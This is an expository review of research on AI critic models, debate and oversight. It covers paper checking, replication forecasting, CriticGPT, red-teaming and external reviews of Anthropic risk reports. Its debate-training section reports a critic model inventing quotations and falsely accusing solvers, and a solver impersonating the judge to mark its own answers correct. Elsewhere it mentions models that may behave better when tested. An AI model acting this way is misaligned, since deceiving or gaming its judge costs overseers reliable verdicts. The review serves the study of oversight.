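Language models may be better at recognising which flaws matter than at finding them. In *To Err Is Human*, the human researchers classed 86 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive. The AI checker classed 76 as substantive, and 62 of these were among the researchers' 86. But the checker detected only 60% of 90 errors that the researchers planted in a separate set of papers. "Substantive" also included mistakes that might only confuse readers, so the checker and the researchers may not agree about which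 mistakes are fatal.

### Can models tell a sound research plan from a weak one?

Deciding whether a study's flaws add up to a serious problem requires more judgement than listing them. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,099 research proposals, which they made by removing the results from papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference. They labelled each proposal sound or weak using the conference reviewers' soundness scores for the original paper, and excluded papers on which reviewers disagreed or gave middling scores. Twelve models then judged whether each proposal's experiments could properly test its hypothesis.

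With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 92% of the sound proposals on average, but also 74% of the weak ones. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, approval fell to 20% for weak proposals, but also to 36% for sound ones.

The strict prompt made the models harsher without making them better judges. The average of the share of weak proposals they rejected and the share of sound ones they approved was 59% with the ordinary prompt and 58% with the strict one, where guessing would score 50%. A rejection also became much less informative, because the models were 3.2 times as likely to reject a weak proposal as a sound one with the ordinary prompt, but only 1.3 times as likely with the strict one. Under the strict prompt, the models resembled Critic A from earlier, who objected to nearly everything.

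GPT-5.4 was the best judge with the ordinary prompt, but with the strict prompt it rejected all 1,099 proposals. It could recognise an obvious flaw. When Ho and colleagues changed 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, its approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. But it approved 35% of the proposals that were weak to begin with. An overseer who tested it only with planted errors of this kind would have expected it to reject nearly all weak proposals.

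Five of the twelve models also took Litvak's test, which allows a rough comparison of the two skills. The last two columns average the share of weak proposals rejected and the share of sound ones approved. GPT-5.4 has two figures from Litvak's test, one with extra reasoning and one without.

| Model | Planted errors caught (of 100) | Comments | Plans judged correctly, ordinary prompt | Plans judged correctly, strict prompt |
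|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 or 60 | 278 or 421 | 70% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 66% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | 63% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 61% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | 59% | 68% |

The link between catching errors and judging research plans well depended on the prompt. With the ordinary prompt, the three models that caught the most errors were also the best judges of the plans. Knowing one subject well can't be the whole explanation, because the tests used different material. With the strict prompt, the link disappeared, and Gemini 3 Flash judged the plans much better than GPT-5.4 despite catching far fewer errors.

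One explanation is that some models are more critical in general. They make more comments, so they catch more planted errors. They also reject more proposals, which makes their judgements more accurate when most models approve too many, and less accurate when a prompt has already made models harsh. If so, Litvak's count partly measures a model's tendency to object. Five models are far too few to be confident of this, but the possibility is another reason to count false alarms.

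Small model size, lack of access to the scientific literature, and prior exposure to the papers don't explain the models' leniency. In one family of Qwen models, the largest approved more of both the weak and the sound proposals than the smallest did. An AI reviewer with access to the literature still approved 66% of the weak proposals at the strictest setting reported. Results were similar for papers from 2026, which were less likely to be in the models' training data.

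The labels are a bigger concern. The conference's reviewers had seen each paper's results, which the models hadn't, and reviewers often disagree about the same paper. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing results, with one researcher per proposal. The models still approved 65% of the proposals these researchers labelled weak. But nobody measured how often human experts agree on this task, so it isn't clear how well a model could do. The test is also about whether a plan would produce good evidence, and a badly planned study can still have a true hypothesis.

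### Can models predict which findings will replicate?

Replication results are a better standard for testing judgement, because they don't depend on a reviewer's opinion of the study. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* reports on the first large attempt to use this standard. SCORE's three automated systems, which researchers had designed to predict human experts' assessments, matched the overall spread of those assessments modestly well but failed to tell findings that replicated from findings that didn't.

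The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) was a public competition in which teams could use language models or any other automated method to estimate the probability that each published claim would replicate. Teams received hundreds of earlier replication results for training, then the text and main statistics of each new claim. In the first round, every team's Brier score was worse than 0.25, the score for always predicting 50%.

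The table covers all three rounds and uses each team's best set of forecasts. The last column compares the fifth of claims forecast as most likely to replicate with the fifth forecast as least likely.

| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Difference in replication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 percentage points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 45 percentage points |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 32 percentage points |

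The improvement in the second round seems real. About 78% of the top-rated claims replicated, compared with 33% of the bottom-rated ones. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a paper on the first two rounds, reports that the median share of claims classified correctly rose from 51% to 63%. More teams took part in the second round, and they could learn from the first round's results.

Beating 0.25 doesn't require much skill, though. In the second round, 55% of the claims replicated, so a forecaster who gave every claim a 55% chance would have scored slightly under 0.25. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* says that models need to score consistently below 0.20 before automated prediction can be a practical way to evaluate research.

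The starting probability was too high for the third round, where the claims came from a different project, on health behaviour, and only 46% replicated. Someone who kept forecasting 55% would have scored about 0.256 and failed to beat the baseline. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams may have relied too much on the earlier replication rates. Their forecasts still separated stronger claims from weaker ones fairly well, but the probabilities were further from the true rates, especially for the claims the teams were most confident about. Some of the decline could also be due to chance, since there were only 41 claims.

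An overseer using such a system on a new kind of AI safety experiment would have the same problem. The system might rank the experiments usefully but be far too confident in all of them, and the overseer wouldn't know until there were enough reruns to correct its confidence.

The competition didn't test whether the best forecasting systems were also the best critics, since nobody asked them to find flaws. Researchers could easily add this test by giving the same systems papers with planted errors, counting the false alarms, and comparing the results with their Brier scores.

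## Do critic models help human overseers reach correct verdicts?

A critic model that judges poorly could still be useful if its critiques help people judge better. Critiques help people find more faults, but fewer experiments have tested whether they make people's final verdicts more accurate, and the results are mixed. People tend to judge more accurately after reading two models argue than after consulting one, but they have struggled to do better than they would by simply trusting a model that is usually right.

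### Why checking should be easier than finding

Suppose a critic model reads 2,000 lines of code meant to stop an AI agent from deleting files, and reports that the code fails when a file's name contains a space. An expert could take a day to find this fault, but the overseer can check it in a minute by making a file with a space in its name and asking the agent to delete it. If most faults are this easy to check, an overseer can use a critic much more capable than they are without having to trust it.

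This assumes that the critic can describe the fault. Saunders and colleagues found signs that models detect some problems they don't describe. A complicated bug can also be spread over many lines, so the critic can't point to a single line as the fault.

The overseer must also be able to check the objection. An objection such as "Your test prompts don't resemble real use" may be correct and important, but nobody can check it by running a command.

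Finally, a critic's failure to find faults has to be good evidence that the work is sound, because an overseer can check a reported fault much more easily than the claim that there are none. Suppose 20% of programs have a serious bug, and a critic catches 60% of these bugs and never raises a false alarm. When it finds nothing, the chance of a serious bug falls to 9%. If it catches only 20% of the bugs, the chance falls only to 17%. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, AI critics more often endorsed wrong answers than invented objections to right ones, so their approval deserved less trust than their objections.

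The same paper has some evidence that checking is easier than solving. Models that solved 60–74% of a set of coding and logic problems correctly judged 76–91% of solutions. But this comparison makes checking look easier than it is, since a judge who approved every solution would have been right roughly 60–74% of the time.

### CriticGPT

In 2024, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the method:

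1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. They also had to check that a critic model missed the bug at least once in three tries.
2. Contractors compared four critiques of the same code side by side. They scored each from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the inserted bug, covered all the serious problems, avoided invented or trivial ones, and was helpful overall.
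3. The researchers trained a second model to predict the overall scores, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly.
4. When using CriticGPT, they generated many possible critiques and picked the best, with an adjustable bonus for making more points.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human reviewers wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

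Models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. The adjustable bonus let the researchers choose between a long critique with more false alarms and a short one that missed more bugs, but they didn't know which would be better for users. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced critiques that were about as thorough as the model's own and contained fewer invented or trivial problems.

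These results all measure critiques rather than verdicts. The closest test of verdicts used ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem in such an answer, a contractor who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated a "flawless" answer without a critique, the rating was similarly poor only 6% of the time.

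The critiques probably changed people's verdicts, but we can't tell how many of the new verdicts were right because nobody had an independent answer to compare them with. Some contractors could have believed in a bug that CriticGPT invented. The 24% also covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and those were probably worse than average.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025) notes that in OpenAI's earlier work, critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. That result also doesn't show whether people became better at deciding which summaries to accept.

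### Two models and a judge

One way to protect an overseer from a misleading critic is to have another model rebut it. In debate, two copies of a strong model argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Proponents hope that false claims are harder to defend than true ones. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, when language models were still too weak to try it. Irving described it to Quanta Magazine as a variant of breaking hard questions into easier ones. For example, if the models disagree about whether three months of logs contain unauthorised deletions, the one arguing that they do has to name a day, and the judge only has to read that day's log.

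Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model advises the judge and must argue for the wrong answer half the time. The early experiments used questions about short stories that the judges couldn't read. Very short debates didn't help, but in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), longer ones led to more accurate verdicts than a single adviser did. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) found that many of the mistakes people made with a single adviser happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has an incentive to point that evidence out. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges of such debates also became more accurate when researchers trained the debaters to win.

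These judges had no strong opinions about the stories, and the debaters knew things the judges didn't. When judges can see all the evidence, debate hasn't consistently worked better than letting them answer alone.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people who already had opinions. The 507 participants answered questions about little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft, and about half started with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated for three rounds. The researchers also gave the debates to AI judges.

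| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people | Debate, then a vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Group of people | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

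The improvement in the first row is less impressive than it looks. Each question had two possible answers, so if the debate just made people guess again, their accuracy would tend to rise from 41% to about 50%. With roughly 90 people in this condition, 57.6% isn't clearly better than that. People in this condition also happened to start ten points below those with a single adviser.

Groups that voted did better, at 62.5% and 65.3%. Discussing the question after the debate added nothing over just voting. An overseer with several reviewers should therefore probably collect their verdicts separately, much as the IDEA protocol does with forecasts.

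Among AI judges, debate helped GPT-5.2, may have hurt Claude Sonnet 4, and lowered the very small Gemma model's accuracy to below chance. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also found that AI judges with greater general capability did better in simulated debates. A developer who replaces human judges with small, cheap models therefore can't assume that debate will help those models too.

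Debate also seems to help least when people start out wrong and most need it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3. An abstract for the paper gives separate gains of 15.2 points for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 for sceptics, who had more often misjudged the claims. This fits the earlier evidence that people are stricter with arguments they dislike.

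A debater's style can also sway judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which persuasive styles of argument moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The experiment used only debates in which the style had already swayed at least one AI model, so the effect in ordinary debates is probably smaller.

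### Trusting a model that is usually right

Debate can easily beat a single adviser who is wrong half the time, because anyone who believes them will do no better than guessing. Real models are usually right more often than that. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told 192 participants that the model was usually but not always right. Everyone could question the model, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

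When a model is right on 75% of questions, a 3-point drop in overseers' accuracy on those questions cancels a 9-point gain on the rest. When it is right on 95%, a 1-point drop cancels a 19-point gain. So as models improve, any method that makes people doubt them becomes less likely to raise overall accuracy. But overall accuracy is the wrong measure for an overseer who is mainly worried about a rare disaster, and who might gladly reject several good answers to catch one dangerous one.

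Checking an answer can also make people more confident in a mistake. In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues had people research GPT-4's answers online, with or without guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even wrong ones. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy in the debates run by Carro and colleagues, where verdicts were right 61% of the time overall but 75% of the time when people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100.

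Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment in which people working with a model did better than either the model alone or people alone. The combination probably did better partly because people knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

A single critique may help an overseer nearly as much as a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. In three of the five pairs of models tested, the share of wrong solutions that a weaker AI judge approved fell by 7–10 percentage points when the critic was added, while the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. Nearly all of this gain came from the critic's first message, and further argument changed few verdicts.

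In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. For one judge, gpt-oss-20B, 67–82% of correct verdicts involved real checking without a critic, but only 16–31% did with one. This judge tended to summarise the critic's assessment instead of testing it. People may do the same when they are busy or the subject is unfamiliar.

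*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the same team's later account, says that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of ability. This could describe the same pattern, since a more capable judge may also be more likely to check. Five pairs of models were too few to tell the explanations apart.

### Do final decisions improve?

Few studies of AI-assisted review measure people's final decisions. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The best human reviewers' criticisms were correct 92.3% of the time. The AI reviewers' criticisms were correct 6–10 percentage points less often, but the AI reviewers raised more significant issues. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed people involved in a large AI conference. Of the programme committee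 members and chairs who responded, 47% agreed that an AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Neither result shows whether editors or conferences made better decisions.

One very small study, reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), did follow a paper to a decision. Four people rated a conference paper after reading an AI critique of it. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the four original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The decision was again to reject it. The new ratings were closer together but not necessarily more accurate, because all four people had read the same critique and may have anchored on it. A conference that gives every reviewer the same AI critique could lose disagreement that would have revealed a mistake.

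The evidence that wrong advice does harm is clearer outside peer review. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested people who were reporting illegal online content under European Union law and had to choose the legal provision that applied. Their accuracy fell substantially when the AI's advice was wrong, and most of all when the wrong advice was nearly right. The study compared ordinary AI explanations, which defend one answer, with "evaluative" assistance, which helps people weigh the possible answers. Evaluative assistance reduced the harm from wrong advice overall. When the AI was correct, accuracy was 82% with evaluative assistance and 87% with ordinary explanations, a difference that could be due to chance, but people decided faster with ordinary explanations.

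None of these studies counted how often a correct critique leads someone to a wrong verdict. This could easily happen if a reviewer rejects a true claim after reading about a real but minor flaw. A critic can also point out a real flaw and persuade no one because of what it wrote earlier. The research group Arcadia Alignment used critics that couldn't reason privately before writing. These critics often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew each one before settling on a real problem, and by then the judge was very suspicious of them.

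### When a critic learns to persuade

A critic that developers reward for changing an overseer's mind will learn whatever changes it, and pointing out real faults is only one way of doing so. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to play two roles. As the solver, it answered a maths problem. As the critic, it reviewed the solution, and a weaker model then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If r is the share of votes for the solver:

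solver's reward = r

critic's reward = 1 − r

If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Under this rule, a critic loses reward by saying that a solution is correct. Kenton and colleagues still told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely later, when it behaved just like a critic told to make the strongest case against every solution.

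The trained critic convinced the judge by pointing out steps that the solver really had skipped. It also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem. In early experiments with no limit on the length of critiques, it wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to this kind of exploitation by default, unless developers restrict the players. They limited critiques to 150 words, which worked but left less room to explain a subtle error.

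Even so, training with this critic was better than training without one. When the solver had no opponent, it learned to impersonate the judge and declare its own answer correct, and its real accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak for much longer. The peak was 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the solver using the correct answers. A dishonest critic can therefore still help produce better work, because the solver's best defence is often to be right, but an overseer who believes the critiques may still be misled.

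Persuasion was also a separate skill from judgement. Kenton and colleagues found that the critic learned to classify solutions accurately when they rewarded it for doing so, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. This may be because the judge was inconsistent or rarely changed its mind. So a critic might correctly classify an answer as wrong and still fail to get the overseer to reject it.

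Researchers test for this kind of drift by hiding the correct answers from both the models and the judge, then comparing the judge's verdicts with those answers during training. If the judge approves more and more solutions while the share that are right stays the same or falls, the model is learning to persuade. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used this check on models training against an AI judge on school maths problems. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%.

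An overseer could use this test on critics of safety cases by mixing in cases with known answers, such as cases about models that developers deliberately trained to misbehave and models with a long record of safe use. These cases would have to look like ordinary ones, or a critic could learn to be accurate only on the tests. The overseer should also record their verdict before and after reading each critique, because a critic can be right about most flaws and still make the overseer's verdicts worse.

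## What do red-teamers and outside reviewers learn about real risk?

A red-teamer who gets an AI agent to delete a user's files has shown that this can happen. An overseer also needs to know how often it will happen in use and how much harm it will cause, and the red-teamer's finding provides almost no evidence about either.

Suppose red-teamers test two agents that each handle a million tasks a day. For each agent, they find a type of request that makes it delete files half the time.

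| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of deletion after such a request | 50% | 50% |
| How often users make such a request | 1 in 10 million tasks | 1 in 10,000 tasks |
| Deletions per year | 18 | 18,250 |
| Average loss per deletion | $100,000 | $20 |
| Total loss per year | $1.8 million | $365,000 |

Red-teamers could write identical reports on Agent A and Agent B, even though B fails a thousand times as often and A does five times as much damage. A may do more damage perhaps because hospitals use it, while B's users keep backups.

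The finding is still useful. If the developer can fix the fault easily, nobody needs to know how often it would have occurred. But an overseer who can't fix it and has to decide whether to release the agent anyway needs the other rows of the table.

### Estimating rare failures

Counting an agent's failures on a sample of ordinary tasks can miss rare ones, as with the 50-prompt test. Even after 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3% (with 95% confidence), or 3,000 failures a day for an agent that does a million tasks daily.

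In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate the probability that a prompt will produce a bad answer, which gives more information than recording only whether it did. Two prompts may both pass a single test even if one has a 1 in 50 chance of producing a bad answer and the other a 1 in 10 million chance. They then measure how the probability for the worst prompt rises as they sample more prompts, and extrapolate to much larger samples.

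The pattern is simple if we write each probability as a power of ten. Every time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the size of the exponent shrinks by the same factor. In this invented example, the first two rows are measurements and the last two are forecasts:

| Prompts | Exponent for the worst prompt | Chance of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.56% |
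| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% |

The exponent shrinks by a quarter at each step. The real method fits a line to the ten worst prompts in the test sample, so a few unusual prompts can skew the fit.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Low forecasts are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

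The average error across these forecasts was a factor of about 50, so those off by more than a factor of ten must typically have been off by a factor of thousands. Most of the probabilities were tiny because this test looked for one exact wording of a harmful answer. In a smaller, more realistic test that counted any useful instructions, the average error was a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

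A model can also be risky when no single prompt is likely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, sending each prompt once gives a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in their data. A red-teamer looking for a single reliable failure could search for months and miss this risk.

The forecasting method's main weakness is that it assumes people will use the model in the same way as in the test sample. Attackers change their approach when something fails, and users find new uses for a model. The largest forecasts also covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test, while popular models receive billions of requests. And a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them would make the forecast too low. But Jones and colleagues point out that deliberately searching for failures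 can turn up some that are too rare to happen in practice and miss others because the search was in the wrong place.

None of this measures harm. A forecast that some user will get dangerous instructions doesn't tell us whether that user could follow them.

### Can novices use what the model tells them?

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious thing in the company's risk report. The failure was large, but to estimate the harm, we would need to know how many contractors asked for such help, what the models told them, and whether they could have used the answers in a laboratory.

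For a long time, people had to guess at the last of these. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research and described it as early-stage and often speculative. It called for both a clear account of how AI could increase the danger and a reliable way to test that account.

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. This rose to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments.

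A nonprofit called Active Site then ran a randomised trial. It gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, with very few instructions. About half could use the internet, and the rest could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results came in, the Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three of the main tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median predictions:

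| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Everyone expected AI to help, and on this measure it didn't. Experts had made the same mistake about METR's trial with software developers.

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the results, mostly because they overestimated how well novices would do without AI. Perhaps people who have done laboratory work for years forget how hard it was to learn. The virologists expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it. There were only 17 virologists, so the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

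The trial is also less conclusive than its percentages suggest, because those percentages amount to about five people in one group and four in the other. The true effect of AI could be anywhere from roughly nine percentage points worse to six points better. That is enough to reject the 15-point gain implied by the overall medians, but AI could still have nearly doubled the success rate. There were some signs of a smaller benefit. The trial's paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), reports that 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. Across all the tasks combined, it estimates that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

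AI helped novices much more when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with little biology background answered written questions or did coding tasks, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. A red-teamer who reads a model's answers is testing something much closer to these tasks than to laboratory work. They could correctly report that the model gives expert advice to anyone who asks, and an overseer could then greatly overestimate what a novice would do with that advice.

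After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters who best predicted the trial's results had started somewhat lower, at 0.18%, but their estimates still varied a lot. This resembles the earlier finding that accuracy on short-run questions barely predicts views about extinction.

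The forecasters also estimated the risk if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Their median estimate rose to 0.7%, a little over double. In the 2025 study, the experts' estimate had risen fivefold on the assumption that AI gained certain abilities, even though doing well on a test is further from making a virus than succeeding in a laboratory is. The two surveys asked different people slightly different questions, so their results don't clearly contradict each other, but they suggest that estimates of harm depend heavily on which evidence forecasters are asked to imagine.

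AI models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. The forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% by 2030. These forecasts may be too low, since most forecasters have underestimated AI progress, and these forecasters may have overcorrected after the first trial surprised them.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

If a developer gives them enough information, outside reviewers can do more than show that a failure is possible. When METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, it found a flaw and also made its own estimate of the quantity in dispute.

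The public version of the report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just under two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

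The difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because of a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. A reader of the public report would have thought Anthropic was safely below this threshold.

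In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, so they thought the report understated how much AI was speeding up research. But they agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

METR could make this judgement because it had seen much more than the report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. Brinsa adds that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

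METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled rests partly on the company's main index of model ability. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. These ranges are wide, but they help an overseer plan in a way that a list of flaws in the report wouldn't.

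METR reviewed another part of the same report with less to work from. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers in that position can check whether an argument makes sense, but they can't easily find out whether the numbers behind it are right.

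Even with the better-informed review, outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR also depends on companies for access, and acknowledged that criticising redactions could reduce its access in future. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

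METR's skill at finding flaws may not have helped it predict what was happening at Anthropic. In its review of the February report, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The objection turned out to be right, but Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration. If so, METR spotted the gap in Anthropic's argument months before it knew that AI was substantially speeding up research there, and it needed eleven weeks with Anthropic's data to find that out.

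Anthropic later moved partly towards METR's view. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November, five days after METR published, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic's statement doesn't independently confirm METR's estimate, because that estimate came from Anthropic's data.

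METR's conclusion that the risk was low is even harder to check. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR disagreed with some of Anthropic's points but agreed that the risk was low, as it did again in both 2026 reviews of automated research. No catastrophe has followed, but that would be the likely outcome whether the risk was 0.01% or 2%.

### Critics who are told to disagree

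Developers often hire red-teamers to attack a system regardless of what the red-teamers think of it. Similarly, organisations have long assigned devil's advocates to argue against a plan. Management researchers have tested whether using devil's advocates improves decisions.

Schwenk (1990), in *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, combined the results of laboratory experiments. Groups and individuals generally made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. The evidence was less clear for dialectical inquiry, in which someone also proposes a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. This is a little surprising, because critics need rival explanations to judge a claim, but a rival plan built only to oppose the first may be a bad one.

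An assigned critic seems less useful than a sincere one. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, compared groups that included someone who really disagreed with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of the three versions of devil's advocate they tried. One explanation is that people feel little need to rethink their position when they know the objection is part of an exercise. However, the experiment measured the ideas people came up with, and a group can have better ideas and still make the wrong decision.

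The likelihood ratio suggests another reason to prefer sincere critics. A devil's advocate is an extreme version of Critic A, who objected to nearly everything, so an overseer can learn only from the content of their objections, not from the fact that they objected. When METR disagrees with a developer, the disagreement is itself some evidence, because METR has often agreed with developers. Sincerity matters most when the overseer can't check an objection directly.

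Sincere critics have a disadvantage too, since people who already believe a model is dangerous tend to be stricter with evidence that it is safe. An overseer could assign critics to search for faults, then separately ask for their own estimates of how often the faults will occur and how much harm they will do. Nobody seems to have tested whether people can estimate this fairly just after spending weeks attacking a system.

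## How can critics be selected and their findings weighed?

An overseer who relies on critics has to choose them and decide how much each objection should count. Researchers have tested some of the practices proposed for doing this separately, mostly outside AI safety, but nobody has tested whether using the practices together leads to better decisions about AI systems.

### Testing critics on flawed and sound work

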